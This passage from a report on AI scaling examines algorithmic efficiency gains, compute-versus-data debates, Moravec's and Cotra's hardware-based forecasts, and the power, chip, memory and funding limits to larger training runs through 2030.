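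Image recognition provides a more direct measurement. In experiments cited by Ho and colleagues, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained published networks and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

### Savings that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues warned that some methods may help only large models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute to explain how a method's benefit can depend on scale. If a new method moves the whole line up, it helps small and large models equally. If it makes the line steeper, the gain grows with compute.

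Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small networks and removing improvements one at a time. Most changes to the transformer, such as how it rescales numbers or marks the position of each word, reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. The improvements also overlapped. The measured saving over an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer, was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

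They then compared the two types at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An early transformer without the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives:

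352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years. A university group training small models would therefore have gained more from waiting for new chips than from using a decade of improvements in network design.

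The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in a measured slope greatly changes the result when extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The product is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. Better training text, which Gundlach's group did not test, could explain some of the difference.

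Credit for progress cannot be divided simply between methods and hardware, because the benefit of a method can depend on scale. If developers kept using today's mixture-of-experts transformers and only enlarged them, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to improve by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. Relative to an ordinary transformer, they would remain about twice as efficient. Using the LSTM as the reference would therefore show rapid progress in methods even if no new methods had been invented.

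*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, compares models and data instead of methods and hardware. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains hardly affected each other, so they multiply to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Ho's halving time implies a faster rate of 2.8 times a year.

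Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, for example by stopping training from breaking down in very large networks. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without losing what they learn from good text. If they are right on both points, their small experiments would understate the value of newer recipes and overstate the value of better data.

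### Compute, data or missing ideas

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that could use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The scaling laws confirm the weakest version of this claim, that more compute improves results.

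It is less clear that compute helped more than anything else could have. Ho attributes a larger share of the gains to compute than to methods, and Gundlach's results suggest that many of the gains credited to methods would have been small without compute. But the transformer's advantage depended on both its design and the compute, so it can't be credited to either alone. Sutton's argument also doesn't imply that existing methods would suffice given enough compute. The LSTM is a general method too, but it gained much less from scale than the transformer did.

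Others think data is scarcer than compute. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla formula, no model trained on the same text as in the example could reach a loss below 2.2. If text ran short, compute alone would therefore not be enough, and each extra chip would bring less benefit.

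Compute can replace some of the missing text. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, as Reflection AI did with Beam, or have a model write new training material. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts serve as data if a program or another model can score them. It is still unknown how far such material can replace human text in pretraining, and Patel and Han did not test this. They warn that if it cannot, the main source of progress in pretraining will run out, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so many times.

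The argument that ideas are missing is based on the human brain, which learns with far less data and energy. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. If the 100,000 GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra each drew 1,100 watts for 145 days, they used about 380,000 megawatt-hours, over 100,000 times as much as the brain.

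Both comparisons overstate the brain's advantage. A child also learns from sight, sound and touch, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A language model learns about many more subjects than any one person, and its developer can copy it for millions of users. Even so, the gap shows that it is physically possible to learn much more efficiently than existing methods have at any scale.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) mentions an estimate, made by applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain, that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate. The Chinchilla law describes how transformers learn from text, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a method that learns as efficiently as a brain.

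Sutskever is among those who think ideas now matter more than scale. In the 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted a new age of research from 2026. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to be enough to transform what AI can do.

The mathematical results of 2026 came without a hundredfold increase in the largest known training run or a method that learns from as little data as a child does. Large advances therefore did not require the ideas that Sutskever considers missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work, but now expects superintelligence by 2030.

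### Compute as an input to research

If the next gains depend on new methods, compute may still limit how fast researchers find them, because they have to test their ideas by training models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily a company can replace experiments with more thinking. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

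Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It describes how a company changes its mix of compute and staff when their relative prices change:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, compute per employee rises about sixfold (2^2.58). If σ is zero, it stays the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more. Compute and researchers can largely replace each other when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either one holds back research no matter how much there is of the other.

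Whitfill and Wu obtained both answers. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute in plain operations. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. Under that assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

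The data don't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company. In the second calculation, they also used training compute to explain research compute, which may have left almost no variation for prices to explain. The fixed ratio is doubtful too, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs.

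The answer matters most if AI systems come to do the research. If they can replace experiments with better ideas, they might improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed number of chips, which researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, this can happen only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

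Gundlach's results suggest that at least some experiments need to be run at large scale. A researcher who compared the transformer and the LSTM only at small scale would have missed most of the transformer's advantage, and might reject a similar idea in the future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gain until the developer has enough training compute to use them.

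Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, accepts the effect in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but expects it to be small. He argues that AI companies probably measure the gain from new methods every few months, at close to their current scale. Their estimates would then include little of the apparent progress that comes from comparing large new models with much older methods. His argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

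More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the assessment that additional work by AI has already about doubled the speed of research without compute limiting it. If σ were zero, extra labour alone could not have had this effect.

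However, Anthropic's supply of chips was growing. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the company had started the year with less than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and would end it with more than 5. Davidson considers it plausible that compute will become a limit later, as AI does more of the research.

Researchers still disagree widely about how much AI could speed up progress without more compute. In November 2026 the host of that podcast brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho's study, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes the question as whether AI could use a fixed pool of compute so much better that ten years of progress would take perhaps six months. He puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20% because he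 finds the evidence too weak. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He expects AI to take over AI research completely, most likely in 2027, and thinks weaknesses such as the need for so much data would then soon disappear.

Researchers compete for chips with paying customers. adipod's *Elon vs OpenAI Trial Drama, Billion Token Context Race, Multi-Agent Patterns 2026*, a set of podcast notes, reports that Anthropic raised its subscribers' usage limits and dropped peak-hour restrictions on its coding tool after gaining access to a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Such limits show that compute was scarce enough for Anthropic to ration it among customers, but they don't show how much its researchers had to go without.

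## Forecasts from hardware growth and the limits ahead

Erdil and Kokotajlo start from what AI systems can already do. An older kind of forecast considered only hardware. The forecaster estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second, extended the past trend in computing power per dollar, and found the year when an affordable machine would match the brain.

### From the retina to the brain

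Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in the 1988 book *Mind Children* and later revised it. Moravec started from the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the revised calculation:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
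2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14.

Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the 1988 estimate was only 10^13 because it scaled up by number of neurons instead of by volume. The 1998 paper gives 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the estimate 10^12. Choosing to scale by neurons or by volume can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold.

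An error of that size matters less than one might expect. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, it moves the date by ten years. The assumed doubling time matters more. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, mentions a new $1,600 Apple laptop that could execute 500 million instructions per second, or about 310 million per $1,000. Starting from that laptop in 1999, reaching 10^14 takes 18.3 doublings:

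| Doubling time | Basis | Year in which $1,000 buys 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Late 1990s, according to Moravec | 2017 |
| 18 months | 1980s, according to Moravec | 2026 |
| 2 years | Decades after the Second World War, according to Moravec | 2036 |
| 2.46 years | GPUs of 2006 to 2021, according to Epoch AI | 2044 |

Moravec's own answer was the 2020s.

### The hardware that arrived

*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Moravec reports that the supercomputer came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

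Whether cheaper machines meet the forecasts depends on the number format. The table divides the peak speed of three Nvidia chips by their price, excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. Meeting the 1988 forecast requires 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000, and meeting the 1998 forecast requires 100 trillion.

| Chip | Year and price | FP32, trillions per $1,000 | 16-bit, trillions per $1,000 | Narrower format, trillions per $1,000 |
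|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2020, $10,000 | 1.6 | 12.5 | – |
| H100 | 2025, $26,000 | 2.6 | 38 | 76 (FP8) |
| B300 | 2025, $55,000 | – | 41 | 250 (FP4) |

In 16-bit arithmetic, hardware met the 1988 target about ten years early and would meet the 1998 target around 2028 if speed per dollar kept growing by 41% a year. The B300 has already passed the 1998 target in FP4. But Moravec describes a typical instruction as adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes about 34 bits. By that standard, $1,000 still buys less than 3% of the target. The 16-bit column is the better guide for neural networks because they can learn with less precise numbers.

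The forecast for memory did much worse. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and observed that computers had always had about a megabyte for every million instructions per second. GPUs have much less memory than that for their speed. Holding 100 terabytes in GPU memory would take about 370 B300s, at a cost of $20 million. Slower memory is much cheaper. Beam's 501 billion parameters would fit into one terabyte, so a useful model evidently doesn't need 100.

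Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, relied on the same kind of trend. *Turing's Prophecy*, his essay from the mid-1990s, describes a chart of every calculator and computer since 1890 as "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic scale. It adds that a dollar bought 16,000 times as much memory as 20 years earlier, which is a doubling every 17 months. At that pace, GPU memory per dollar would have risen about 6,000-fold between the Tesla C870 of 2007 and the B300 of 2025, but it rose only fivefold. The comparison is unfavorable to GPUs because their price also pays for the processor and for much faster memory, but it shows that a trend in one component can break while computing as a whole keeps getting cheaper.

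### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. One is to count the operations needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Another is to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did. A third is to use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.

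Joseph Carlsmith gave most weight to the modelling method, which suggests 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a higher estimate by the researcher Tim Dettmers, of at least 10^21 FLOP/s, and argues that the question is still open.

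One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its 16-bit peak, so by Carlsmith's central estimate a single chip has matched the brain's speed since 2022. Even 10^21 FLOP/s would take only about a million H100s, fewer than the 1.5 million in the largest known data centre. Existing hardware is fast enough by either figure, but speed alone has not reproduced the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith warned against drawing that conclusion. The estimates assume that there is enough memory and bandwidth and that the right software already exists. In machine learning, creating the software means training, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. One image-recognition network took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

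### Cotra's forecast from training compute

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore forecast the compute needed for training. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The main calculation starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it to 10^16 to allow for the methods of 2020. By the scaling laws of the time, a network of that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters and need about 10^13 training examples:

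training compute ≈ 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^13 examples × seconds per example

The last quantity is the most uncertain. Predicting the next word gives a model feedback after about a second, while a research project might give none for years. The estimate is 10^29 FLOP if each example takes one second and about 10^34 FLOP if each takes a day.

Cotra therefore combined several possible requirements. The figures below are central estimates from a guide to the forecast by Epoch AI.

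| Basis for the estimate | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds to years | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra raised this figure sharply because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's. Training GPT-6 Astra took almost 1,000 times the original 10^24 FLOP.

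The forecast then compares these requirements with what a developer could afford. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years, that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on one run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. It could not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would be about $440 billion in 2045. For a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, near the middle of the table, 25 years bring ten doublings:

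needed in 2045: 3 × 10^34 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP

affordable in 2045: 10^17 × 2^10 FLOP per dollar × $440 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP

A model with this requirement would therefore become affordable shortly before 2045. Across all the requirements, the chance that the model would be affordable was about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, that models might learn to do such research by training on short tasks, and that recent progress had been surprisingly fast.

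### Errors about hardware and errors about ability

A forecast based on hardware growth can fail because it gets the hardware trend wrong or because it assumes the wrong link between hardware and ability. DARPA's advisers in the late 1980s got the trend wrong, expecting machines about 200 times faster than those that arrived. Moravec and Cotra mostly got the trend right.

Cotra's inputs imply that $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025:

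10^17 FLOP per dollar × 2^2 × 10^9 dollars = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, took an estimated 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPU price-performance, almost exactly what Cotra assumed.

Predicting which abilities machines will gain from faster hardware is much harder than predicting the hardware's growth. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected general-purpose robots in factories and some homes between 2000 and 2010, robots capable of learning by 2020, and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. By 2026, AI systems had proved major mathematical theorems, but the household robots had not arrived on schedule. A single estimate of the whole brain's computing speed gives no information about which abilities will come first.

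The largest error in Cotra's forecast was probably the assumed rate at which methods improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites a comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data implied 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on the image-recognition experiments that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, and had called this estimate the least researched part of the model.

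The size of the error depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, which is disputed. If it falls threefold a year, the requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP shrinks to 5 × 10^29 by 2030, close to the largest run that Epoch AI considers possible by then. At 1.9-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured, it would still be 5 × 10^31, a hundred times more. The apparent case for replacing 2050 with about 2030 therefore depends mostly on the higher rate.

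Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected to the whole approach because a new kind of AI could make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such AI had appeared by 2026 and that progress had remained fairly smooth. But Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 now looks more accurate than Cotra's median.

Forecasts based only on the price of computing also leave out growth in budgets. Epoch AI puts growth at fivefold a year for training compute and 3.5-fold a year for its cost, so higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute on a log scale (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5). A developer with a constant budget could have increased training compute less than tenfold between 2020 and 2026, while the leading models' compute grew about 10,000-fold.

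### The 2024 projection for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. For each of four possible limits, it estimated the largest training run developers could carry out by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
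| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate started from the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed per watt, and training would last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

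Just over two years later, several of the inputs can be compared with what happened. The range for chip capacity combines Epoch AI's forecast of 30 to 100% more GPUs a year with its forecast for the speed of each chip.

| Quantity | Forecast in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 9 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026 at fourfold growth | 9.4 × 10^26 (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) |
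| Speed per chip | 1.44-fold a year | 1.42-fold (H100 to Rubin, 16-bit) |
| Speed per watt | 1.28-fold a year | 1.29-fold (H100 to Rubin, 16-bit) |
| Capacity of chips sold | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | Nearly 1 gigawatt |
| All US AI data centres | About 30 gigawatts by 2030 | More than 5 gigawatts expected at Anthropic alone by the end of 2026 |

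The forecast for the largest run was close partly by luck, because the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong by much more than the gap between the forecast and the estimate. The match for chips is more informative. Nvidia kept releasing a new generation every two years, and speed improved at the expected pace. The power forecast looks cautious, because it assumed that the best-supplied company would have about a third of US AI capacity, or 10 gigawatts, in 2030, and Anthropic may have 5 gigawatts in 2026.

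To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level. That is slower than the recent trend and close to the 3.6-fold annual growth that would remain if training runs stopped getting longer in 2027. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030.

### Smaller transistors and shorter numbers

Engineers have often predicted the end of chip progress too early. Moravec describes warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips measured about 3 micrometres, and again in 1996, when they approached 0.1 micrometres. Manufacturers overcame the predicted limits both times. But progress has slowed. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 16 times as many transistors as the V100 of 2017, but it uses two dies instead of one. The number of transistors per die grew eightfold in nine years, doubling every three years instead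 of every two as in Moore's law.

Physics allows much more efficient computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit, while an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation. Even if each operation involved erasing 10,000 bits, efficiency could improve 25,000-fold before reaching the limit. That would take about 40 years if efficiency kept improving 1.28-fold a year, so until 2030 the slow rate of improvement matters more than the limit itself. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving long before they reach the limit, because leakage prevents manufacturers from lowering their voltage much further.

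Shorter number formats will soon stop helping. The 4-bit format that Nvidia introduced in 2024 has only 16 codes, a 2-bit format would have four, and a 1-bit format two. Halving the number of bits usually doubles throughput, so even if networks could learn with one bit, going from four bits to one would give only about a fourfold gain. Much of that gain may be unattainable, since Nvidia kept some layers in the 16-bit format BF16 even when training with FP4.

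### Memory, packaging and delays between chips

In 2024 the scarcest inputs for AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI reported that memory makers had sold almost all their production until 2026. Forecasts of growth in memory production or demand ranged from 45 to 60% a year. Much of the recent increase in production came from factories that had previously made ordinary memory.

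TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a year later, and then by 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000. Silicon was less scarce, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant manufacturing process.

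Chip capacity has grown faster than memory production partly because newer chips do more arithmetic per gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A Rubin GPU has 288 but is equivalent to almost nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so it has about 32 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. The same supply of memory therefore supports more computing capacity, but programs are more likely to run out of memory or bandwidth before they can use all of it. Memory speed has also been a problem, and Rubin's bandwidth fell short of Nvidia's original figure.

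The total supply of AI chips still looks sufficient for the 2030 projection. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million if one laboratory could get a fifth of the supply. Companies had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2027. These counts use 8-bit speed, so a developer training in 16 bits would have to wait longer for enough chips.

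Data transfer sets a separate limit, because adding chips cannot shorten a sequence of steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose a developer trains one model in data centres around the United States, connected by 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre. A signal needs 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each update takes two trips:

300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

With 60 million tokens per update, the model could process about 10^16 tokens, enough for a training run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Distance alone is therefore not an obstacle before 2030.

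Traffic inside a data centre may limit training sooner. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that data movement begins to constrain training runs beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, possibly within about three years, and puts a hard limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2028. Developers could go further by processing more tokens per update, provided that larger batches still help the model learn.

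### Power and construction

With current chips, the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP depends mostly on the number format. Suppose Rubin GPUs train for 8.6 months at 30% utilisation, and each uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use. In 16-bit arithmetic the run would need about 7.4 million GPUs and 18 gigawatts. In FP8 it would need 1.7 million GPUs and 4 gigawatts, if utilisation did not fall. Chips released before 2030 should reduce both figures.

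Building power plants is cheap compared with buying the chips they would run. Epoch AI estimated that H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they use, while a gas plant costs $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture equipment. The United States has made large expansions before, adding 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

Companies can build gas and solar plants in less than two years, and transformers can take up to two years to arrive. But new power plants in the United States have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line typically takes ten years. A developer who needs several gigawatts in 2030 therefore has to either use grid connections that already exist or are well advanced, or build power plants beside the data centre.

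Construction also limits how quickly developers can respond to demand. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so one that opens at the end of 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026. This makes forecasts for the next two years fairly reliable. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about two and a half times the current record, 14 months later. At that rate capacity doubles every 11 months, compared with every seven months recently. Unless someone finishes a larger site first, growth in the capacity of the largest site is about to slow.

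### Money

In 2024, Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It argued that they might, because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and AI that could do even part of their work would justify enormous investment. By late 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion. Companies are evidently willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips in total, but that spending is split among many developers, who also use the chips to serve customers.

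Spending on the largest runs cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. The chips for GPT-6 Astra's training run cost roughly $550 million, counting only the share of their working life that the run used. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $290 billion in 2031. That is roughly 1% of US GDP, which Cotra considered the most anyone would pay. Developers may reach their limit earlier, because the equipment would cost several times as much to buy.

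After that, training compute could grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper, plus a little for economic growth. At the recent improvement of 40 to 50% a year, a tenfold increase would take six or seven years, compared with 17 months at the growth rate since 2020.
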